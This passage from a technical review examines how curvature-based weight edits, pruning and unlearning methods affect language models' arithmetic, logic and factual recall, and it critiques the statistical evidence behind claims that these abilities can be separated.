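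This has the form of a double dissociation, but it does not separate facts from logic, because Balanced Subnet also spared most of the logic tasks. Some of Balanced Subnet's losses may also reflect its tendency to produce nonsense. The model edited with it scored 0.4% on sorting words alphabetically, compared with 13.6% for the unedited model. Merullo and colleagues give no benchmark scores for a random cut or for SVD truncation, either of which would help show whether the arithmetic loss is specific to low-curvature directions.

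### How well logic survives

In a Bluesky post describing the published chart of results, Kellogg (2025) lists five kinds of task in the chart's logic group: Boar Etruscan, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), logical deduction, tracking objects and Boolean expressions. The next table shows the last three in full, along with three other BigBench-Hard reasoning tasks outside the group. The second column gives the score a model would get by guessing.

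| Task | Guessing | Unedited | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 50% | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 33% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 20% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 14% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 36.0% |
| Tracking 3 objects | 33% | 34.8% | 37.2% | 38.0% |
| Tracking 5 objects | 20% | 20.4% | 19.2% | 23.6% |
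| Tracking 7 objects | 14% | 15.2% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Web of lies | 50% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Formal fallacies | 50% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 45.2% |
| Navigate | 50% | 70.8% | 62.4% | 66.4% |

In the tracking tasks, several people swap objects and the model has to work out who ends up with what. These tasks are very weak evidence about the edit's effects because the unedited model had almost no ability to lose. It scored 34.8% with three objects and 15.2% with seven, which is about chance. It was also near chance on formal fallacies.

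The gain on Boolean expressions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the BigBench-Hard scores are multiples of 0.4%, as they would be with 250 questions per task, so a gain of 4.8 points is 12 questions. With 250 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 points for the first score and 2.5 for the second. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

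√(2.7² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.7 points

The gain is 1.3 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The scores are not independent, because both versions of the model answered the same questions, so the standard error depends on how many answers changed. If the edit fixed 24 answers and broke 12, the gain is 12 with a standard error of √36 = 6, which would be borderline evidence of a real improvement. If it fixed 40 and broke 28, the standard error is √68 ≈ 8.2, and the evidence is weak. Merullo and colleagues do not give these counts. This was also the largest gain among 27 tasks, and the largest of many noisy changes usually overstates the real effect.

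The published example of improved Boolean reasoning is weak evidence that the edit improves reasoning. The models had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The unedited model copied "and" as "or" and answered "True". The edited model copied "and" correctly and answered "False". But like the unedited model, it also grouped the terms in the wrong order and took "False or not (True)" to be true, two mistakes that happened not to affect its answer.

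The best evidence that logic survives comes from the tasks on which the unedited model did clearly better than guessing. The score hardly changed on web of lies, where the model must use a chain of statements about who lies to work out whether someone is telling the truth. The average score across web of lies, Boolean expressions and the three logical deduction tasks rose by 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so the true effect could be a drop of a point or two, but not much more. However, these problems are all short, and testing a model of this size cannot establish how the edit would affect long or difficult reasoning.

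Navigate, which asks whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, is the main exception. The score fell by 8.4 points, or 21 questions, which is about twice the standard error. Solving these problems requires adding up the steps in each direction, so the loss may be another case of failing arithmetic. That would fit the other results, but if researchers count every reasoning task that gets worse as arithmetic, no result could disprove the claim that logic survives. A fairer test would compare routes of single steps only with routes that have the same turns but larger numbers. If arithmetic is the problem, the edited model should do worse mainly on the routes with larger numbers.

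### A correct plan and a wrong sum

One GSM8K problem shows the arithmetic loss in isolation. It asks for the total number of sheep in three cities, where Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The unedited and edited models both calculated 4 × 20 = 80 sheep for Charleston and 2 × 80 = 160 for Toulouse, and both wrote the sum as 20 + 80 + 160. Their outputs differed only in the total, which the unedited model correctly gave as 260 and the edited model gave as 220.

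Merullo and colleagues say that other pairs of answers were less alike, so this example shows what can happen, but not how often. But it fits other findings about word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models built an abstract representation of the operation a problem required before carrying it out. An edit could damage the calculation and leave that representation intact. If so, giving the edited model a calculator should restore much of its GSM8K score. Merullo and colleagues did not try this, but it would be an easy way to measure how much of the loss comes from arithmetic errors.

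Small losses in arithmetic add up over a long problem. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each calculation right from 98% to 90%, the chance of getting all four right in a four-calculation problem falls from 92% to 66%. But compounding can't explain all of the loss, because the model also kept at most 74% of its score on SimpleMath, a set of single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers. If accuracy on every calculation in GSM8K had fallen as much, the model would have kept at most about 40% of its score on problems with three calculations, yet it kept 66% overall. Calculations in word problems seem to survive the edit better, perhaps because they often use small or round numbers. The edited model got 4 × 20 and 2 × 80 right, and a model may well have memorized such products.

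### Many small rules

Kellogg summed up the result as "Math requires a lot of memorization". Merullo and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the 7B model may have memorized the arithmetic problems themselves, or that exact calculation may require directions in the weights that are used for little else. Studies of how other models add and subtract have found methods between looking up stored answers and the procedure children learn at school.

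*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) traced simple arithmetic to individual neurons in four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama3-8B needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of its middle and later layers to answer correctly. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. When Llama3-8B is given "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number.

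Neurons can together determine an answer that none of them singles out alone. Suppose one neuron boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers below 165, and a third boosts numbers that end in 8. The only number all three boost is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics".

To test this account, they switched off all the neurons of one type and gave the model sums that matched the type's pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on sums that did not match. For individual sums, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in Pythia-6.9B, even at early stages of training. When Llama3-8B got a sum wrong, it usually had enough matching neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

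On this account, the curvature edit might delete or weaken some of the rules, and the rest would no longer narrow the options to one answer. That would explain why the edited model's total of 220 was wrong but plausible. The error does not mean that the model had memorized the sum. Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules themselves as memorized, but they say the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization of whole problems. A rule such as "even minus even is even" applies to problems the model has never seen.

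### A precise mechanism for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each circle works like a clock with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, 7 and 17 are in the same place, because the clock records only the last digit. To add 5 to 7, the model turns the hand from 7 by five hours and lands on 2, the last digit of 12. The hundred-hour clock gives the approximate size of the answer, and the smaller clocks make it exact. A standard identity shows how a network could do this by multiplying and subtracting:

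cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the models do this multiplication, so that part of the method remains a hypothesis. The representation is well supported. When they removed the directions that hold the circles, GPT-J did about as badly as when they removed everything it had stored about the number. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also reports that periodic number representations recur across pretrained language models.

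Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced much of the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons, 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, that do addition in several tasks. Two of the researchers who developed the curvature edit also worked on this study. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February. It uses largely the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%.

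These 28 neurons also show that the two accounts overlap. Each one activates at regular intervals, such as on every tenth sum, so it could count as one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. Neurons with the same period also work together to turn one of the clocks. The remaining disagreement is about whether neurons like these form a loose collection of rules or a compact mechanism.

The curvature edit cannot settle this disagreement, because in both accounts addition relies on a few directions that most text does not need, and such directions tend to have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions could hold "precise and sophisticated structure" instead of memorized content.

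The location of the edit suggests that it may not have damaged addition. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, layers 14 to 18 build the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the 28 neurons are in layer 18. Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2's 32. If OLMo-2 works in a similar way, the edited model still computes most sums correctly but fails to turn them into answers. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier to predict the sum from the activity in layer 22. The edit leaves that layer unchanged, so if the correct sum is already there, the edit must have damaged the step that turns it into an answer.

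The mistakes could also provide evidence. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work on long additions in which noise pushes a carried digit over a boundary, so models tend to be off by one. A precise mechanism with some added noise should produce many off-by-one errors. Losing one of several clocks should produce answers that are far off but still correct on the other clocks. The numbers 220 and 260 match on the clocks for 2, 5 and 10 and differ only on the clock for 100. Confusing them fits either a damaged hundred-hour clock or a missing rule about the range of the answer. Telling these explanations apart would take hundreds of errors.

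### Rare or memorized

A simpler explanation, which covers both facts and arithmetic, is that the edit may remove whatever is rarely used, whether or not the model has memorized it, because weight directions that few passages use look flat on average. Arithmetic would suffer because few words in ordinary text require it.

The results for facts support this. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations, such as the link between a country and its capital. Overall accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.4%, but unevenly. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by a few points or not at all. Accuracy on the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive, fell by up to 78% of its original level. The model must have memorized each country's largest city, because no rule would produce the answer. If the edit removed all memorized content alike,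 accuracy on these facts should have fallen too.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions and supplies a relevant fact for each. When the researchers left that fact out, the model had to rely on its own knowledge, and it scored 80.4% before the edit and 80.0% after. Its score on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, fell only from 75.1% to 73.1%. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognize the answer, which may be easier than producing it. Still, common knowledge seems to survive much better than the general figures for fact recall suggest.

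The ranking of relations has a weakness because it measures frequency only indirectly. Merullo and colleagues sorted the relations by how closely each follows a linear pattern, in which one simple transformation leads, for example, from any country to its capital. They used earlier measurements of this from a different OLMo model trained on different data. Linearity usually goes with frequency, but it could also protect a fact from the edit directly, because all the facts of that kind would share directions in the weights.

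Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly different tasks use the flattest half of the directions in the edited layers. Memorized text used them about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions with the fact supplied in the prompt. SimpleMath used them more than ordinary text did. The tasks that relied most on flat directions also lost the most in the edit. However, the published comparison covers only four tasks, and the same pattern would appear whether memorization or rarity made the directions flat.

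To test whether frequency matters to the edit, researchers could re-estimate curvature from a text sample with many more sums, then repeat the edit at the same setting. If the choice of sample matters as much as it did for Bernstein and colleagues, the directions used for addition should have higher estimated curvature, and arithmetic should survive. Arithmetic could still be memorized, though, since adding memorized passages to the sample should protect them too.

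To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary rarity and memorization independently. They could train a small model on text that contains invented facts, such as the birthplaces of imaginary people, and invented rule-based operations on numbers, with some of each appearing often and others rarely. After the edit, they would test the operations on numbers that had not appeared in training, to make sure the model was using the rule. The two explanations predict different results for the common facts and the rare operations.

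| | Appears often | Appears rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule | Survives on either explanation | Lost only if the edit removes what is rare |
| Arbitrary fact | Lost only if the edit removes what is memorized | Lost on either explanation |

The test would need to match the total amount of text for the rare operations and the rare facts. It would also need to match how confident the model is about each, because confidence lowers the curvature estimate too.

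The OLMo-2 results include rough versions of the two informative cases. After the edit, the model could still recall the largest cities of countries, which are arbitrary facts that appear often, but it got worse at addition, which follows a rule that most text does not use. Both results favor rarity as the explanation, although neither was a controlled test. If that explanation is right, the curvature edit does not separate knowledge from reasoning. It would remove rare techniques along with rare facts and keep plenty of common trivia, so the remaining model would not be the cognitive core that Karpathy wants.

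### Recall that takes some working out

Goodfire places arithmetic and fact recall between pure memorization and logical reasoning, as abilities that mix memory and computation in different proportions. Two studies from 2026 found that recalling even a single fact often involves computation.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B factual questions without supplying any sources. Each model can answer either immediately or after writing out a chain of reasoning. Most of the questions required only one fact, so there was nothing to break into steps, but all three models still found more correct answers when they reasoned first. Reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's success on one benchmark, SimpleQA-Verified, when the model had many attempts at each question. It did not clearly help more on questions that called for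 several steps than on simple ones.

Part of the gain came just from having more room to compute. The team replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. First-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second benchmark. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank.

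Real reasoning helped more than filler because models tend to mention related facts before they answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Recalling one fact evidently makes the next easier to retrieve. However, models that invented facts while reasoning were more likely to give a false answer.

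*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning also improves recall in smaller models. Forcing models to skip their reasoning lowered recall by an average of 6.9 points. The drop was much larger in some cases. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a later relative of the model that Merullo and colleagues edited, answered 55.1% of TriviaQA questions with reasoning and 41.4% without.

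They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its score on test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and it improved by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries it had not trained on. The training probably made stored facts easier to recall, since it is unlikely to have taught the model many of the answers it newly got right. But the model's written reasoning did not look clearly better, and it often reached the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it gained only 0.6 points, so easier recall doesn't help much with facts the model probably never stored.

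A closed-book score depends on both what a model has stored and how well it can retrieve it. When the curvature edit lowered the TriviaQA score from 78.0% to 64.8%, it may have deleted facts, or it may have damaged the computation that retrieves them. Letting the edited model list related facts before answering, and giving it many attempts at each question, would help tell these apart. Any answers it recovered this way would still have been stored in the weights after the edit.

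## What pruning removes first, facts or reasoning

The curvature edit impaired OLMo-2 7B's recall of facts and, to a greater degree, its arithmetic, but left most of its logic intact. Pruning allows a broader test because developers use it to make models cheaper to run, and researchers have measured its effects on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Deleting individual weights tends to make models forget facts while they can still learn from examples in the prompt, whereas deleting whole layers tends to damage their mathematics while they can still answer factual questions. Differences in testing explain much of this apparent conflict, which could otherwise be read as a double dissociation, with facts and reasoning in different parts of the network. The researchers who deleted weights mostly used different tests from those who deleted layers.

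### Deleting individual weights

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. Their main method, SparseGPT, works through a model one layer at a time. It runs a small sample of text through the model, collects the inputs X to each weight matrix W, and looks for a matrix Ŵ that has the required number of zeros and changes the outputs as little as possible:

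minimize ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. Wanda is simpler and leaves the surviving weights unchanged. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.2 on an input of strength 2 scores 0.4, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. Neither method looks for memorized content.

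Jin and colleagues chose tasks that depend on stored facts to different degrees. Besides closed-book and open-book questions, they used "overriding" questions, which come with a passage that gives a made-up answer, so a model that answers from memory gets them wrong. The last group of tasks involved no facts. The prompt showed 32 lists of four whole numbers, each labeled according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a new list. The table gives the largest share of weights they could delete before the four models' average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

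| Task | Weights deleted |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | 40% |
| TriviaQA with evidence | 50% |
| Natural Questions with evidence | 60% |
| Overriding questions | 70% |
| Labeling lists (linear rule or small neural network) | 60% |
| Labeling lists (decision tree) | 70% |

The most convincing evidence is the contrast between closed-book and open-book questions, because both require a short written answer that exactly matches the correct one. Smaller, unpruned models showed the same pattern. Moving from OPT-30B to OPT-13B lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while OPT-6.7B stayed within 5% of OPT-30B on open-book questions.

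The labeling tasks are weaker evidence about reasoning. A model could do fairly well by copying the label of the most similar list in the prompt, without any chain of inference. Two of the three tasks also have only two labels, so guessing scores 50%. If the full model scored 70%, a 5% relative drop would take it to 66.5% and erase more than a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Jin and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the tasks were too easy to show damage. They used longer lists until the models could barely learn the rule, and accuracy still held up under heavy pruning.

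They also pruned the MLPs and attention layers of LLaMA-13B separately. Deleting 60% of the MLP weights lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 14% more than deleting 60% of the attention weights, while the two cuts harmed labeling about equally. This fits the view that MLPs store facts. But the model's MLPs hold about twice as many weights as its attention layers, so the MLP cut was about twice as large, which could also explain the larger drop. The similar results on labeling don't rule this out, because labeling usually survives a 60% cut to the whole model.

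Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas a small, general-purpose set of parameters could handle many kinds of in-context learning. They did not test this idea, which resembles Karpathy's argument for a cognitive core. If they are right, almost any pruning will remove some facts from a model.

### Deleting whole layers

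A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ))

If f adds very little, deleting the layer should change little. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which layers to cut. For every block of n consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the vector that enters the block and the one that leaves it:

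d = (1/π) × arccos(x(ℓ) · x(ℓ+n) / (‖x(ℓ)‖ ‖x(ℓ+n)‖))

The distance d is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. They deleted the block with the smallest distance, which was usually in the deeper half of the model but did not include the final layer. Then they "healed" the model by training it a little more on web text.

When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2 70B, the model kept nearly all of its MMLU score until more than 40% of its layers were gone, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% of layers for Mistral 7B and 20% for Qwen models. But Llama-2 70B's score on GSM8K word problems began to fall with the first cuts. Gromov and colleagues took this as initial evidence that shallow layers matter most for knowledge and deep ones for reasoning. The results on BoolQ, their other main benchmark, complicate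 this interpretation. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, and scores on it held up about as well as those on MMLU, so the models also kept the ability to read an answer from the prompt.

Models trained to write long chains of reasoning can be even more fragile. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from one such model, Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, collapsed after the loss of one layer and was near zero once 10% of layers were removed. In a separate test that limited how long the model could reason, the version missing one layer still improved with more time. With two or three layers missing, extra time made little difference, and further training on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not restore the benefit.

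*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) supports the division by depth with a different kind of evidence. It compares the activity inside two models when they answer immediately and when they reason first. The lower layers behave similarly in both cases, while the higher layers behave differently. This shows where reasoning changes a model's activity, but not whether the higher layers also hold facts.

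### What further training brings back

Retraining can show whether a cut destroyed an ability or only disturbed it. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (February 2026), Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They removed either the layers whose outputs were most similar to their inputs, as measured by Block Influence, or layers from the end of the model backward. They then trained each pruned model on answers that the unpruned model had written to a large set of prompts.

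With Block Influence, Llama-3.1-8B recovered to 91.4% of its original performance on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, but to only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write out an answer, such as mathematics problems or code. Guessing inflates the multiple-choice figure, since it would average about 32% on those benchmarks. If the full model averaged 70%, the pruned one would score 64% and retain about 84% of its advantage over guessing, still clearly more than the 63.4% on written answers.

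Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of three pruned models on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems, which helped, but not enough.

| Model | Original GSM8K score | After pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Some of the lost ability was basic arithmetic. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, then gave 32 × 6 as 364. To test arithmetic separately from text generation, Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability. Across three model families, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% with retraining.

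Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, whose developers had removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens, with the original model as teacher. The original scored 58% on the single-digit questions. Even after that training, the pruned model scored only 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. They treat this evidence as only suggestive because the model differs from their own in many ways. Its developers reported better results after further stages of training that included mathematics and code, so recovering the lost ability may depend more on the right training data than on restoring the missing layers.

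### Small errors over many steps

Multi-step problems can exaggerate damage. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get 20 steps in a row right only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If pruning lowers its accuracy to 97% per step, its score on one-step questions falls by 2 percentage points, while its score on 20-step problems falls from 82% to 54%. A researcher who tested facts with one-step questions and reasoning with 20-step problems would conclude that pruning had mainly damaged reasoning, although accuracy per step had fallen equally in both. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

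Compounding of this kind probably explains part of the loss, but it can't explain all of it. Accuracy on the single-digit arithmetic questions fell by more than half, even though they require only one token of output. Shrestha and colleagues also removed layers one at a time and found that summaries of news articles, which take many tokens to write, mostly held up, while mathematics and code did not.

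Gromov and colleagues tested the idea more directly by having Llama-2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. If errors compounded, small cuts should have lowered its score, but the score stayed fairly flat. This is limited evidence against compounding, because doing so had already lowered the full model's score from about 69% to 43%, and guessing gives 25%. The model may also have known many of the answers already, in which case mistakes in its written reasoning would not matter much.

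Gromov and colleagues also found that scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell with any cut. They count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, but Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, count it as a knowledge task and found that Llama-3.1-8B needed mainly its early layers to do it. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) argues that most tasks lie on a continuum between the two. A finding that "reasoning" fails first can therefore depend on how a researcher labels a benchmark.

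### The same questions, scored differently

Song and colleagues also isolated the effect of scoring by removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scoring their answers to MMLU questions in different ways. When scoring compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed answers, which requires no writing, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The questions required the same knowledge each time, so the scoring method alone changed which layers appeared necessary. This also makes the flat result for written reasoning in Llama-2 70B harder to generalize. That model was much larger, and healing may have repaired its ability to write.

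A pruned model can also find the right answer but never finish its response. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deleted individual weights from reasoning models and gave them mathematics problems that the full versions had solved. When they raised the share of deleted weights in a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. Of the unfinished attempts at 60%, 41.4% already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then kept rechecking its work until it ran out of tokens, and quadrupling the token limit rarely helped.

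When Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned models the full model's solutions, the pruned models still assigned a high probability to stopping where the full model had stopped, at least until 70% of the weights were removed. The researchers also improved accuracy without retraining by adding a fixed vector, chosen to encourage stopping, to the pruned models' activations. Some of the reasoning loss measured by benchmarks is therefore a failure to stop, which does much less harm on factual questions with short answers.

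However, more than half of the unfinished attempts did not contain the right answer. The attempts that finished may also have been on easier problems, which would make the surviving ability look stronger than it was. Repetition also doesn't fully explain the failures when layers are missing. Wang and colleagues saw similar loops in their models, but Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain layers ruined mathematics scores while the text stayed fluent.

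### Facts and reasoning in the same model

Several recent studies test factual knowledge and reasoning in the same pruned model, which avoids comparing one team's models with another's. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to prune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested knowledge with closed-book questions from MuSiQue, which require recalling several facts in sequence. For reasoning, they used FOLIO and Temporal Sequences, logic tasks that supply all the facts in the prompt.

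| Weights deleted | MuSiQue | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning. At 40% pruning, the model lost more than half of its MuSiQue score but only two of the 19 AIME problems it could solve. However, these results come from single runs on 100 MuSiQue questions and 30 AIME questions. At 50%, in averages over three runs, AIME had the larger proportional loss, falling by nearly two-thirds from 65.6% to 23.3%, while MuSiQue fell by half from 13.3% to 6.7%. The logic tasks held up longer than both. Zhang and colleagues also observe that harder reasoning benchmarks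 collapse earlier, which fits the results better than a division between knowledge and reasoning. The same pattern would appear if all the tasks relied on one shared resource and each failed once too little of it remained.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also deleted individual weights, as Jin and colleagues had, but found that mathematics failed before facts. The method ranked weights by the Optimal Brain Damage formula and removed them gradually while training continued. After 70% of the weights were removed, Qwen3-8B-Base kept 56% of its original score on closed-book questions (14.4%, down from 25.9%) but only 32% of its original score on GSM8K math problems (28.1%, down from 87.6%). Both tests required written answers, so the difference can't be due to one of them being multiple choice, but it could be due to errors compounding over the steps of a math solution.

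The pruned model also made a different kind of mistake from the curvature-edited OLMo-2, which had set up a sum correctly but added it up wrong. In one example, the pruned model did the arithmetic correctly but set up the problem wrong. It was asked for the pay of someone who worked 45 hours, with a higher rate after the first 40, and it correctly calculated the overtime rate of $12 but added it only once instead of five times.

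Even within one model, whether knowledge or reasoning suffers more can depend on how much is cut. In *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. They made each token use fewer experts, without deleting any weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses eight experts per token. With six, it kept 97.5% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions and a slightly larger share on mathematics and code. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge and 13.5% on mathematics and code.

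Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors that compound in long answers. Guessing also contributes, since it would score about 31% on their knowledge benchmarks and almost nothing on mathematics. If the full model averaged 70% on knowledge, a pruned model that kept 60.4% of that score would keep only about 28% of the full model's advantage over guessing. The reversal is not a double dissociation, because both scores were lower after the deeper cut.

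### What a real double dissociation would take

None of these studies reports a double dissociation between fact recall and reasoning, which would require using the same model and the same pair of tests. Jin and colleagues tested recall with written answers and in-context learning with number lists. The main layer-pruning results come from testing knowledge with multiple-choice questions and reasoning with mathematics. These results don't show whether removing layers spares free recall of facts, or whether it damages the labeling of number lists.

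The results of pruning also depend on the text used to choose which weights to remove. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports accuracy gains of up to 17% on mathematics and code over existing pruning methods, using a procedure designed to preserve the reasoning that models write out. When pruning based on ordinary text damages mathematics, the damage may therefore partly reflect how little mathematics that text contains, a weakness the curvature edit shares.

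Two findings hold up best against these objections. Deleting weights harms recall before it harms reading, even when both require the same kind of short answer, and deleting layers harms arithmetic even when the model has to produce only one digit. These findings are compatible because reading and arithmetic are different abilities, and neither represents reasoning as a whole. They also resemble the results of the curvature edit. Logical reasoning from facts given in the prompt has survived well under both the curvature edit and weight pruning, but the layer-pruning studies provide little evidence about it.

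A direct test would be to prune weights from one copy of a model and layers from another until both had the same perplexity. Each copy would then give written answers of similar length to closed-book questions, open-book questions, one-step sums and short logic problems. If removing layers preserved more factual recall but less logic than removing weights, the case that facts and reasoning use separate machinery would be much stronger. If it preserved more factual recall and less arithmetic but the same amount of logic, the difference would be in calculation. The present evidence fits this second outcome at least as well as the first.

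## Locating and unlearning particular memories

Pruning and the curvature edit delete whatever falls below a threshold, so nobody chooses which passages or facts are removed. A publisher who wants one novel removed from a model, or a person who wants their home address removed, needs a more targeted edit. A developer can make that edit without other harm only if the item is stored in identifiable weights that little else depends on.

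These requests also differ in what they target. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) splits what most researchers call "unlearning" into two tasks. It uses "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular training data, such as one user's records, and keeps "unlearning" for removing a concept or behavior of which the available examples are only a sample. Deleting the effect of a novel's text is untraining, while making a model unable to discuss the novel's characters is unlearning. Unlearning the characters is harder because reviews and fan sites mention them too.

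### Searching for the weights behind a passage

Merullo and colleagues compared the curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, which uses optimization to search for the weights behind memorized passages. Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced Balanced Subnet in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025), where it performed best of 17 methods on small transformers and on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

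The method needs a forget set of memorized passages and a retain set of other text. It gives every weight a score and switches off a small share of the weights according to their scores. It then adjusts the scores, leaving the weights themselves alone, to minimize (in outline)

loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set

Each weight is either on or off, so a small change in its score usually has no effect, and ordinary gradient descent would not update the scores. The method therefore runs the model with the on-off mask but ignores the rounding when calculating the score updates.

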